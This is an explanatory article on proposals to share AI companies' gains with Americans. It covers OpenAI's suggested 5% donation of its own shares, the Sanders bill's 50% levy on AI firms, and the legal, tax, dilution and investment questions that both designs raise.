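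Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so 5% of the company was worth about $42.6 billion. That is less than half the value of Alaska's fund, and about $125 for each American.

The companies' positions at the time of the last reports were as follows:

- OpenAI had suggested the donations but made no public commitment. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, and when NOTUS asked about the talks, a spokeswoman pointed to the April paper.
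- Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had neither agreed nor refused on the record. An unnamed person told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Anthropic itself declined to comment. NOTUS had heard the same from an unnamed source in June, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim to have spoken to all the companies.
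- Google and Meta had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.
- SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had talked with the White House about donating stock to Trump Accounts, according to Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*. The company had announced no gift, but its president, Gwynne Shotwell, had pledged some of her own shares.

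Anthropic has said nothing about donated shares, but it has said it is exploring another way to share the gains from AI, a "digital dividend", which The Financial Express describes as payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. A tax would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, whereas a donation would cost only the companies that agreed to make one.

### How a donation of shares works

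A company can donate a stake in itself by issuing new shares to the fund. To give the fund 5%, a company with 1,000 shares has to issue about 52.6 new ones, which would be 5% of the new total of 1,052.6. Issuing 50 would give the fund only 4.8%, because the total would rise to 1,050.

A company with N existing shares would need to issue N × f ÷ (1 − f) new shares for the fund to own a fraction f of the company. If it had 1,000 shares, it would issue about 10.1 new ones for a 1% stake and 1,000 for a 50% stake.

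Maria's ten shares used to be 1% of the company and are now 0.95%. Every other owner's percentage also falls by a twentieth. When a company sells new shares, it gets money in return, but here it gets nothing. If the company was worth $500,000 before the gift, it is still worth $500,000, so the price of each share falls from $500 to $475. Maria loses $250. All the existing owners together lose $25,000, which is what the fund gains.

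A shareholder can also donate existing shares. If a founder with 100 shares gives 50 of them to the fund, the company still has 1,000 shares and the fund owns 5%. The founder bears the whole cost, so Maria loses nothing. Shotwell's pledge works this way. She plans to give one SpaceX share, worth $165 when she announced it, to each of about two million children. Brad Gerstner, a large investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, has encouraged "founders/companies" to donate shares, which covers both methods, according to a Financial Times report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

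If OpenAI issued new shares and donated them to the fund, all of its existing owners' stakes would lose value. When the company reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Later fundraising has reduced these percentages. The loss would affect the many employees who hold shares as part of their compensation, as well as savers whose pension funds have invested in OpenAI or Microsoft.

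The Foundation's share of the cost is awkward for OpenAI. The Financial Times reports that the Foundation has more than $200 billion, mostly unspent. If nearly all of that is OpenAI stock, a 5% donation would cost the Foundation about $10 billion, nearly a quarter of the total gift. The Foundation's mission is to make sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity, so part of the donation would move money from a charity that can help people anywhere to a fund for Americans.

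A company's directors would also have to justify the gift to its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profits against a stated public purpose. This gives them more room to donate shares than the directors of Meta or Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it isn't clear whether it would contribute 5% of the whole company or a smaller amount that reflects its AI business.

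### Why the fund would have no cash at first

A fund with $42.6 billion of OpenAI shares could not pay anyone until OpenAI paid dividends or the fund sold shares. Dividends look a long way off. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 and total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029. Those projections may be out of date, but even a profitable AI company might prefer to spend its money on computing power rather than dividends.

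The fund could sell shares instead. This is difficult while a company is private, because there are few buyers and the company can usually restrict sales. Selling is much easier once the company is listed on the stock market, although existing shareholders often have to wait about six months. Selling $42.6 billion of shares at once would push the price down, and the fund would miss any later growth. If it sold 4% of its shares each year, it would raise about $1.7 billion for the whole country at the March price.

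The fund's percentage would also fall whenever OpenAI issued more shares to raise money or pay employees. If the number of shares grew by a quarter, the fund's 5% would become 4%. The donation agreement could entitle the fund to extra shares to keep it at 5%, but this would dilute the other owners more.

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for stock market listings in June 2026, according to The Financial Express. OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, which would make a 5% gift worth up to $50 billion. But if a company issued the donated shares after its listing, the people who had just bought its stock would help pay for the gift.

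### What the government can do without Congress

On 3 February 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *A Plan for Establishing a United States Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The order gave the Treasury and Commerce secretaries 90 days to write a plan covering the fund's financing, investments, structure and management, and asked them whether the fund would need legislation. It did not create a fund or provide any money. In May 2025 the White House said the two departments had developed plans but it had made no final decision. More than a year later, the two secretaries, Bessent and Lutnick, still disagreed about where AI shares should go, which suggests there was no working national fund to receive them.

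Meanwhile, the government acquired stakes in individual companies, most famously the chipmaker Intel. Intel was due to receive billions of dollars in grants under the CHIPS Act, which Congress passed in 2022 to subsidise chip factories in the United States. In August 2025 the administration converted grants into a 9.9% stake at $20.47 a share. Bessent explained that Trump had asked why taxpayers who gave Intel grants shouldn't "participate in the upside" (Fox Business, *Bessent says Trump exploring stakes in 'other industries' after Intel deal*).

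Intel's existing shareholders were diluted, but the company received public money for its new shares, whereas an AI company that donated shares would receive none. The government also had a strong bargaining position with Intel, which needed capital and was waiting for grants. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums from private investors, and the administration has no comparable grants to convert into shares.

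AI companies constantly need capital for data centres, so the government could offer them new funding in exchange for shares. The Financial Express describes this as one of the routes under discussion. But taxpayers would then be buying the shares, and Congress would normally have to approve the money.

The government has made many deals like this. NOTUS counted direct investments in at least ten companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated the number of ownership stakes at about 20. Its count includes warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) and "golden" shares, which carry special powers such as a veto. Separately, the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. These deals show that a president who controls grants or licences can get a lot from companies without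 a new law, but not that a president can turn the proceeds into a citizen dividend.

Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, states that no legal mechanism exists for giving Americans equity in AI companies. NOTUS's sources were more cautious and called the mechanism unclear. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* says a deal would "likely" need an act of Congress. There are three main legal difficulties:

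- Federal departments can accept some gifts, but generally only to support their own work. It is doubtful that this covers tens of billions of dollars of shares held for the benefit of every citizen.
- Federal agencies can't create a corporation to run the fund unless a law specifically allows it.
- Officials must normally deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, and the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated it. Dividends and the proceeds of share sales would therefore need Congress's approval before they could go to citizens.

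The last problem is the most serious. An administration might find a way to accept and hold shares, as it holds its Intel stake, but regular payments to several hundred million people would almost certainly need a law. Alaska's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about that state's dividend in 2017. A law would also protect the fund from a future president who wanted to close it.

Trump Accounts offer a partial way around this because Congress has already created them. According to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025), charities can contribute for a whole group of children, such as those born in a particular year, and these gifts don't count towards the annual limit of $5,000 per child. The Dell family used this route to pledge $6.25 billion, or $250 each for 25 million children. But by law the accounts may hold only funds that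 track the broad American stock market. The Treasury said in the summer of 2026 that donated stock could go into the accounts, but didn't explain how this would comply with the law.

The simplest solution would be for a charity to sell its AI shares and put the cash into the accounts. The OpenAI Foundation might be able to do this without waiting for Congress. Children would then own a small piece of the whole stock market instead of a piece of OpenAI, which would be less risky. But adults would get nothing, whereas OpenAI's April paper proposed a stake for every citizen.

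### What a donor could gain

Giving away 5% of a company doesn't necessarily make its owners poorer. If the gift raised OpenAI's valuation by about 5.3%, from $852 billion to $897 billion, the owners' remaining 95% would be worth as much as the whole company was before.

The most obvious reason for companies to donate shares is to win public goodwill. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by NOTUS, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and local opposition has obstructed data centres. Trump expects that if people benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". That is plausible, but a small stake that pays nothing for years may not win over a family worried about its electricity bill. Investors told Axios that the proposal looked like a PR stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with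 the administration.

A donor might also hope for faster government approvals. Tom's Hardware points out that news of the 5% suggestion came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Export controls had also forced Anthropic to disable two of its models for most of June. If the government owned part of OpenAI, each delay would reduce the value of its own shares. That would give it a reason to avoid delays, which would benefit OpenAI but create a conflict of interest. Altman first raised the idea in early 2025, long before these disputes, so they can't be its origin, though they may have made it more attractive in 2026. A federal stake would help less with data centres, because state and local officials issue many of their permits.

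The Next Web interprets the 5% offer as a hedge against Sanders's much larger demand. Altman's early conversations with Trump came before Sanders's bill, but the bill gives every AI company a new reason to prefer a small voluntary gift. At the March valuation, half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion.

Investors may also pay more for a company that they expect the government to rescue. The Decoder notes that a bailout becomes more likely once the government owns a stake. Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies with such heavy losses "a bailout in a blazer". That description is unfair to donated shares, since the company would receive no public money when it handed them over. The risk is that a failing company could later argue that letting it collapse would wipe out every American's savings.

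Intel's share price rose nearly 400% after the government took its stake, according to Axios. This is weak evidence that a public stake raises a company's value, because other chip stocks rose sharply too. Intel also received public money for its shares.

### Companies that stay out pay nothing

The main weakness of a voluntary fund is that a company can benefit from the goodwill without contributing. Suppose two AI companies are each worth $800 billion, and each gift of 5% of a company's shares improves the industry's reputation enough to raise the value of both companies by 3%. The table shows what the first company's existing owners would have in each case.

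| | The other company donates | The other company doesn't donate |
|---|---|---|
| **The first company donates** | $806 billion | $783 billion |
| **The first company doesn't donate** | $824 billion | $800 billion |

If both companies donate, each company's owners end up with $806 billion, slightly more than the $800 billion they started with. But each company's owners are better off if it doesn't donate, whatever the other company does. The 3% is invented, and a company would have a stronger reason to donate if the government gave it special treatment in return. Even so, the example shows why Altman would want the other developers to match OpenAI's contribution.

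Altman could promise in writing to donate 5% once Google, Meta and Anthropic had signed the same promise. If they refused, it would cost OpenAI nothing, and they would be under pressure to explain why. But any one of them could block the whole plan. If OpenAI went ahead alone, it might gain an advantage. David Sherman of io.net, a company that sells computing power, told Axios that a stake in OpenAI would give one company "a government stamp of approval" while smaller developers struggled to afford AI.

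A voluntary fund could also end up with shares in the wrong companies. A company that expects to need government help has more reason to donate than one that expects to make large profits without it. The fund might therefore own shares in the companies most likely to fail but not in those that end up earning the most. Even if all of today's leading developers joined, a company founded in 2028 could overtake them, and the fund would own none of it unless its founders also donated shares.

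## Could a law make AI companies pay into the fund?

If Congress required every large AI company to contribute, no company could gain goodwill from the fund while leaving others to pay for it. Companies could contribute shares or cash. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would take half the shares of every large AI company. In 2021, Altman proposed a slower levy on shares. Taxes on the AI sector would fund Anthropic's "digital dividend".

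### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company whose AI businesses have gross receipts of more than $200 million a year. Gross receipts are sales before costs, so a company that loses money, as OpenAI does, would still have to pay. Four kinds of business count as AI:

- running data centres that develop or operate AI models at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need
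- making chips, computers and networking equipment for those data centres, or for training and running models at scale
- developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year
- researching or making advanced robots

Bernie Sanders's proposed AI tax would extend well beyond chatbot developers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay.

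American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that each company would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury 50% ownership, doubling its total number of shares. The Treasury would get half of every class of share, including voting shares, and the company would have to issue them even if its own rules forbade it. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would also have to give the Treasury an equal number to keep the public's stake at 50%.

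A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The AI business would become a company that does nothing else, has no owner in another line of business, and shares no directors with companies outside AI. The tax would apply only to this new company, so it would not cover Amazon's online shop, although Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) says the government would get half of "everything from Amazon to Nvidia".

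A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party.

The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs. Sanders has said this could pay everyone about $1,000 a year at first. But Congress would have to appropriate the money, and could spend it on healthcare, education or housing instead, so nobody would have a right to a cheque. Under the bill, a payout can't require a sale of the fund's shares. This seems to leave the commission free to sell them if it chooses, although Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell them.

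The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion "at current valuations". A half stake worth that much implies that the AI businesses are worth $14 trillion in total. The press release doesn't list the companies or explain how Sanders's staff valued AI units inside larger firms. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* puts half of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion. It adds that this could rise once OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, when it expects each company to be valued at more than $1 trillion.

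Both estimates use prices that investors paid when they expected to keep all their shares' profits and votes. The fund's half would be worth less if the law made investors more pessimistic. A 30% fall would reduce $7 trillion to $4.9 trillion.

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it has become law by then, though Sanders could introduce it again.

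### Other compulsory designs

Altman wanted to tax companies in shares five years before OpenAI proposed its Public Wealth Fund. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he described an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares from the fund. Altman estimated that each person's payout could reach about $13,500 a year within a decade if the value of American companies and land roughly doubled.

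For a company worth 25 times its annual profit, Altman's yearly tax of 2.5% of market value would equal 62.5% of that profit. The company would pay in shares and keep its cash, but its owners' stake would shrink every year. The original shareholders would have about 78% of their initial stake after ten years and about half after 27. Altman's tax would therefore need almost three decades to take as large a share as Sanders would take at once. It also covered large companies in every industry, so nobody would have had to decide which ones count as AI companies.

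Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, published a plan for an American Solidarity Fund in 2018. Every adult would hold one share, which they couldn't sell, and receive an equal dividend. Bruenig listed several ways to build up the fund, including making companies issue new shares to it, taxing their market value, borrowing to buy assets and transferring property the government already owns. Like Altman's fund, this one would own a broad range of companies. Bruenig wanted to spread the income from capital, whether or not AI increased it.

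The taxes behind Anthropic's "digital dividend" could fall on profits, on sales or on each use of a model. A company with large sales and no profits would owe nothing under a profits tax but a lot under a sales tax, part of which it could pass on to customers. In an essay quoted by Roll Call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as a supporter of sovereign wealth funds, but supporting such funds is not the same as endorsing a 50% tax.

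The capital taxes in OpenAI's April paper include higher taxes on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets. OpenAI did not link these taxes to the Public Wealth Fund. Congress could, but shareholders would pay them, and only when they sold their shares. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a different fund, the AI Horizon Fund, which the industry would pay for. According to the Tax Foundation, he suggests several options, including taxes on AI companies' profits or revenues, but does not choose one.

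### How a stake compares with a profits tax

According to the Columbia Gorge News, Sanders told reporters that Trump and the AI companies were offering only "5% of our profits back into the government", whereas he wanted public ownership. The difference in money between the two can be much smaller than it sounds.

Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion in profit before tax. It pays the 21% federal corporate tax, which is $2.1 billion, and distributes the other $7.9 billion to its shareholders. A fund with a 5% stake gets $395 million. If the government instead charged an extra 3.95% tax on the $10 billion, it would also collect $395 million. The private shareholders would be left with $7.505 billion in both cases.

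If the corporate tax rate is t and the fund owns a fraction s of the company, the stake yields s × (1 − t) of pre-tax profit. For the 50% stake in Sanders's bill and a 21% tax rate, this is 39.5%. His bill would therefore take as much of the distributed profit as raising the tax on AI businesses from 21% to 60.5%. The existing corporate tax is already much like a non-voting 21% stake in every profitable American company.

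The two methods differ once the company does something other than pay out all of its profit:

| What happens | Fund with a 5% stake | Extra tax of 3.95% |
|---|---|---|
| **The company earns $10 billion and distributes all of it after tax** | $395 million | $395 million |
| **It earns $10 billion and reinvests all of it after tax** | No cash, but the shares should gain value | $395 million |
| **It loses $10 billion** | No cash, and the shares may fall | Nothing, and lower tax in later years |
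| **It earns and distributes $10 billion, but Congress has cut the corporate tax to 15%** | $425 million | $395 million |
| **It earns and distributes $10 billion, but Congress has repealed the extra tax** | $395 million | Nothing |

A fund that owns shares can gain from a rise in their price before the company makes the profits investors expect. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March depended almost entirely on money that investors expected it to make later. A fund that owned 5% could in principle sell some of its shares to those investors, who would then bear the risk that they were wrong. A government that relied on a profits tax would have to wait for the profits, perhaps for many years. *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz on which Sanders based his bill, gives this delay as one of its main arguments for taking shares. It also points out that Tesla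 paid almost no federal income tax on more than $11 billion of income over three years. But Tesla paid no dividends in those years either, so a fund with Tesla shares would have had no income to distribute.

The press release on the bill says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is misleading, because the fund would own half of each company and so bear half of any loss in value. Sanders made a better argument in an interview call reported by Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*: "We’re not buying it. We’re getting it." The public wouldn't have paid for the shares, so it couldn't lose money spent on them, though it could lose income it had come to depend on, as could happen with a tax.

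A stake is also harder to undo than a profits tax. A future Congress could repeal the tax in an ordinary budget law. To undo a stake, it would have to sell the shares or give them back, and voters would notice trillions of dollars of public property changing hands. But Congress could also leave the fund alone and stop appropriating the payments, and then people would get nothing from it.

A tax on sales would produce the most dependable cash for a fund that aimed to pay people soon. A stake would do better if a few AI companies became enormously profitable much later. Congress could use both, starting with a small tax and letting the fund hold its shares for longer.

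### Do AI profits belong partly to the public?

Alaska already owned its oil when it set up its fund. In a Senate speech, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders (2026) argued that Americans also have a claim to AI, because companies trained their models on "our collective human intelligence", including books, songs, scientific research, Facebook posts and Reddit comments. He said that companies had taken this work without permission or payment, and that it was time "to reclaim what was stolen".

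The main objection is that this would justify taking almost anything. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) notes that houses, refrigerators and books also depend on knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. The post, on a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that writers whose work a company has used illegally should sue for damages. If the government took the shares instead, those writers would get no more than anyone else.

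Bearer-Friend and Polcz have a reasonable answer to the second point. Most of the training material came from ordinary people who wrote posts or uploaded videos and never registered a copyright. Nobody could trace each person's contribution to a model or work out a fair royalty, and most of the payments would be tiny anyway. A public stake would compensate all of these people together. There is a precedent for paying with shares. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave a 23% stake in Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to people whose photos it had collected. But Clearview had agreed to the settlement, and the stake went to the people who had made the claim.

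The common-knowledge argument supports paying something to the public, but it is no reason to choose 50% over 5%. It also fits some companies on Sanders's list much better than others, since a chipmaker doesn't need people's online writing to design a chip. The people who wrote the training material live all over the world, but the money would go to people in the United States.

Economic rent offers a stronger basis for a tax, because it doesn't depend on who wrote what. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz distinguish two sources of gains. Innovators can earn more than they spent on innovating, for example because patents or a lack of competitors let them charge high prices. New technology also changes wages and prices, which makes some people richer even though they did nothing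 to bring it about. If AI needs more land and electricity, for instance, people who already own land or power plants gain. A government can tax these windfalls to compensate workers who lose out. If it taxes only the rent, people still have the same reasons to invest.

The share of an AI company's profit that is rent is hard to measure. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on developing AI. Nine fail, and the tenth is worth $150 billion. Measured against its own costs, the winner has made $140 billion of rent. But investors spent $100 billion on the ten companies, and would not have done so without the chance of a very large success. As a group, they have gained only $50 billion. If the government takes half of the winner, they are left with $75 billion and have lost $25 billion. They would not have invested if they had expected this.

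A government can avoid this problem by sharing the costs as well as the gains. If it had refunded half of the $100 billion and then taken half of the $150 billion, investors would have spent $50 billion and received $75 billion. Norway does roughly this with oil companies, taxing their profits at 78% but offering generous deductions and refunds to those that make losses. Sanders's bill has no such refund, so it would take half of the companies that succeeded and leave investors with the full cost of those that failed.

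The argument about rent therefore supports taxing very high AI profits, but more cautiously than Sanders proposes. It also suggests looking at different companies, since Nvidia already makes enormous profits from AI chips while OpenAI has been losing money. If competition drives AI developers' prices down, as the Volokh Conspiracy expects, customers will get most of the benefit and there will be little rent to tax. A profits tax would then automatically collect less from those developers.

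### Nationalisation and weaker investment

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warns of weaker investment and of nationalisation, in which the government takes over private businesses. Sanders openly wants a say in how the companies are run, and giving the Treasury half of the votes would partly nationalise them. Half would usually be enough to win, since many small shareholders don't vote. But a government can collect the same money from non-voting shares or a profits tax, so the nationalisation objection applies more to how Sanders would use the stake than to a compulsory contribution.

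The worry about investment is more convincing. Although a tax on existing shares can't undo investments that companies have already made, investors might fear a second tax, and Sanders's rule on new shares would affect every future funding round.

If a company is worth $200 billion after paying the tax, the fund and the private owners each have $100 billion. If it then raises $10 billion from new investors to build a data centre that is worth exactly what it cost, the company is worth $210 billion and the fund's half is worth $105 billion. The new investors want $10 billion of shares for their money, which leaves the earlier private owners with $95 billion. They have lost $5 billion on a sound investment, and the fund has gained $5 billion without paying anything. The data centre would have to add $20 billion to the company's value for the earlier owners to break even.

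The same rule would also make paying employees in shares more expensive. Companies could avoid this cost by borrowing or by investing their profits, because the fund would then bear half of the cost through its existing shares. But young AI companies have little profit and need a lot of money, so the rule would be hardest on them. Congress could fix much of this by exempting new shares sold at a fair price, but the public's percentage would then fall over time.

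Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that any forecast about investment is speculative, but they think the returns on AI are probably high enough for investment to continue despite the tax. That may be true for a small stake, but they give no evidence that it would be true for half of the equity. Investors could find a company's shares much less attractive if half of the votes went to people who don't have to put profits first.

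Axios also objects that the tax would take money from pension savers whose funds own AI companies. It would, but equal payments to Americans would still leave most of them better off unless the companies lost a great deal of value. The richest tenth hold more than 80% of household stocks, even counting retirement accounts, so they would bear most of the cost to American families.

### How companies could avoid paying

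Sanders's staff anticipated several ways companies might avoid paying. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, businesses would have to report purchases of AI products and services above $25 million, which would help the Internal Revenue Service find sellers that hadn't declared themselves. Companies under common control would count as one, so an owner couldn't split a business into pieces that each sold $199 million. If a company underpaid, the Treasury would calculate a penalty from a 60% stake instead of a 50% one. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy describes a $1 million penalty for failing to pay, but the bill sets that penalty for failing to file a tax return.

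The $200 million threshold would still distort decisions. A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its equity. If investors valued a company just below the threshold at $4 billion, one new contract could cost its owners $2 billion. Many companies in that position would turn the contract down or delay it. A levy that started at 1% and rose gradually with sales would avoid this jump.

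Owners could also take money out of a company before the tax applied. A company might borrow $50 billion and pay it to its shareholders as a dividend, which would leave the Treasury with half of a deeply indebted company. The bill includes a rule on share buybacks but none on large dividends. Its definition of equity also leaves out loans and contracts that pay an investor part of a company's revenue, so investors could switch to those. The Treasury could write regulations against some of this, but companies would have a strong incentive to find ways around them and good lawyers to help.

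Moving abroad would be harder. US tax law would treat a foreign company that bought an American AI company as American if the AI company's old shareholders owned more than half of the buyer. The same would apply if its managers stayed in the United States and at least 25% of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. A company with substantial business in its new home country could be exempt. These rules wouldn't stop a researcher from founding a new AI company in London or Toronto. The bill's definition of an AI company isn't limited to American firms, but the United States could hardly force a Taiwanese chipmaker to issue shares to the Treasury.

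A profits tax has a different weakness. A multinational can reduce its American profits by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its software and charge the American parent for using it. If the fund owned part of the parent company, it would share in the whole group's profits, wherever they were reported. International rules also limit this kind of avoidance. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits* cites an OECD plan that includes a 15% minimum tax.

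The hardest problem is to separate AI from the rest of a large technology company. The government could take half of a company's shares without knowing what the company is worth, but it would need to know what belongs to the company. Google, for example, uses AI models in its search engine, which earns money from advertising. If Google put the models and data centres into a new AI company, it could first sign a contract that let the search engine use them at cost for 20 years. The advertising business would keep the profits, and the public would own half of a company that made none. To prevent this, officials would have to judge whether the price was fair, which would be difficult because nobody else buys quite the same service.

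Meta could argue that it receives much less than $200 million from selling AI, because it has used its AI models mainly to improve its own apps and advertising. The bill doesn't specify how much of the income from those apps and ads would count as AI income. Lawyers and accountants would be unlikely to settle such questions within the 90 days allowed for separation, since large companies often need a year or more to split off a single division.

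Altman's 2021 plan avoids nearly all of this because it taxes whole companies. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, a later article about the bill by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, calculates that 2% of the shares of every company listed in the United States would be enough for a trillion-dollar fund. This would also give the fund a stake in any industry that gained from AI. But a supermarket chain with no AI profits would pay the same percentage as Nvidia.

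### Constitutional questions

A compulsory transfer of shares would almost certainly end up in court. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and a post on the Volokh Conspiracy argues that taking half of a company's stock is plainly confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. If Congress could avoid paying by using the word "tax", it could take half of someone's house in the same way. The post appeared before Sanders published the bill, which would make companies issue new shares and let shareholders keep their existing ones. But the existing shares would carry half as much of the company's profits and votes, so a court might not think the difference matters.

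Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 Supreme Court ruling. Maryland required companies that packed oysters to give the state a tenth of the empty shells, which it put back in Chesapeake Bay so that new oysters could grow on them. The court upheld this as a lawful tax. The ruling is good evidence that a tax doesn't have to be paid in cash, but it is much weaker support for a tax that takes half of a company and half of the votes. It also concerned a state's power to tax, which has different limits from Congress's.

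A second obstacle is that the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population. If the courts treated the levy as a direct tax on property, a state with 1% of the population would have to supply 1% of the money. For a $7 trillion levy, that would be $70 billion even if the state had no AI companies, so no workable version of the bill could meet this requirement.

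Sanders's bill therefore describes the levy as an excise, a tax on an activity, which doesn't have to be divided among the states by population. The Supreme Court gave some support for this in 1911, when it upheld a federal tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, even though Congress based the amount on their income. But Sanders's levy would depend on who owns the company, and a company with ten times the AI sales of another would owe the same 50%. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect lawsuits on both grounds and consider the scope of the rule on direct taxes far from certain.

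If the government lost a Fifth Amendment challenge, it would have to pay fair market value for the shares, up to $7 trillion by Sanders's estimate. A smaller levy on non-voting shares would be easier to defend as a tax, especially if companies could pay in cash instead. A cash tax on AI profits would be even safer legally, because the Sixteenth Amendment lets Congress tax income without dividing the tax among the states.

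## What should the fund invest in?

OpenAI's paper describes a fund with "diversified, long-term assets" in AI developers and in the firms that use AI. Donated shares would be much less diversified. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each gave 5%, the fund would own parts of four companies, or of just one if only OpenAI donated. It would gain nothing from a bank that cut its costs with AI, although OpenAI wanted people to share in that kind of growth too. To match OpenAI's description, the fund would have to sell most of the donated shares and buy shares in other companies.

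How many of its AI shares the fund should sell depends on its purpose. A fund meant to pay people a steady income should spread its investments widely. If it is also meant to protect people against losing work to AI, there is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the AI shares.

### Keep the shares, sell them or hold a mixture

Suppose the fund starts with $100 billion of donated AI shares. The simplest strategy is to keep them. If they double in value, the fund has $200 billion, and if they fall by 80%, it has $20 billion.

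The fund could instead sell a fifth of the donated AI shares each year for five years and put the money into a broad index fund, which holds hundreds or thousands of companies in proportion to their market value. If prices don't change for two years, the fund will have $60 billion in donated shares and $40 billion in the index. If the donated shares then halve in value and the index stays level, the fund will have $70 billion, compared with $50 billion if it had sold nothing. But if the donated shares collapse in the first year, gradual selling will save very little.

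A third strategy is to hold a fixed mixture, such as 30% in AI shares and 70% in the index, and restore it every year. If AI shares double and the index gains 10%, a $100 billion fund grows to $137 billion. AI shares make up $60 billion of that, so the fund sells $18.9 billion of them to get back to 30%. If AI shares halve and the index loses 10%, the fund falls to $78 billion and has to buy $8.4 billion of AI shares. The rule makes the fund sell after prices rise and buy after they fall, which officials would find hard to do on their own judgement. It could also make the fund keep buying shares in a failing company, so the 30% should cover many AI companies and not only the donors.

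Even the S&P 500, a broad index of large US-listed companies, has a lot of exposure to AI. According to the British magazine Prospect, seven large technology companies that invest heavily in AI make up about a third of the index's value, up from just over a fifth in 2022. If those seven halved in value and the rest stayed the same, the index would lose about 17%. A worldwide index would reduce this risk but not remove it. Norway's fund invests in about 7,200 companies, and technology still accounts for almost a third of its shares.

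### Limits on selling

A fund can't diversify until it can sell its shares in a company, which is hard while the company is private. OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026, but Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026) cites a Reuters report from later that month that the company might wait until 2027.

When a company lists on the stock market, its existing owners usually agree not to sell their shares for a set period. This agreement, called a lock-up, is meant to keep a rush of sales from pushing the price down. Anthropic, which listed on 19 November 2026, is releasing its locked shares in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule: up to 303 million shares on 15 December, another 303 million on 5 January, and 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. About 1.7 billion more will follow shortly after the company publishes its annual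 results.

Anthropic hasn't announced any gift to a public fund, but a 5% stake would be about 670 million of its 13.4 billion shares. For comparison, the company sold 1.127 billion shares in its listing, and 857 million changed hands on the first day. If 100 million shares traded on a normal day and the fund limited its own sales to 5% of that, it would need 134 trading days, more than six months, to sell the stake. Selling faster would probably mean accepting lower prices. Many employees and early investors will be free to sell in the same months, and *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) suggests that their sales could determine whether the share price holds.

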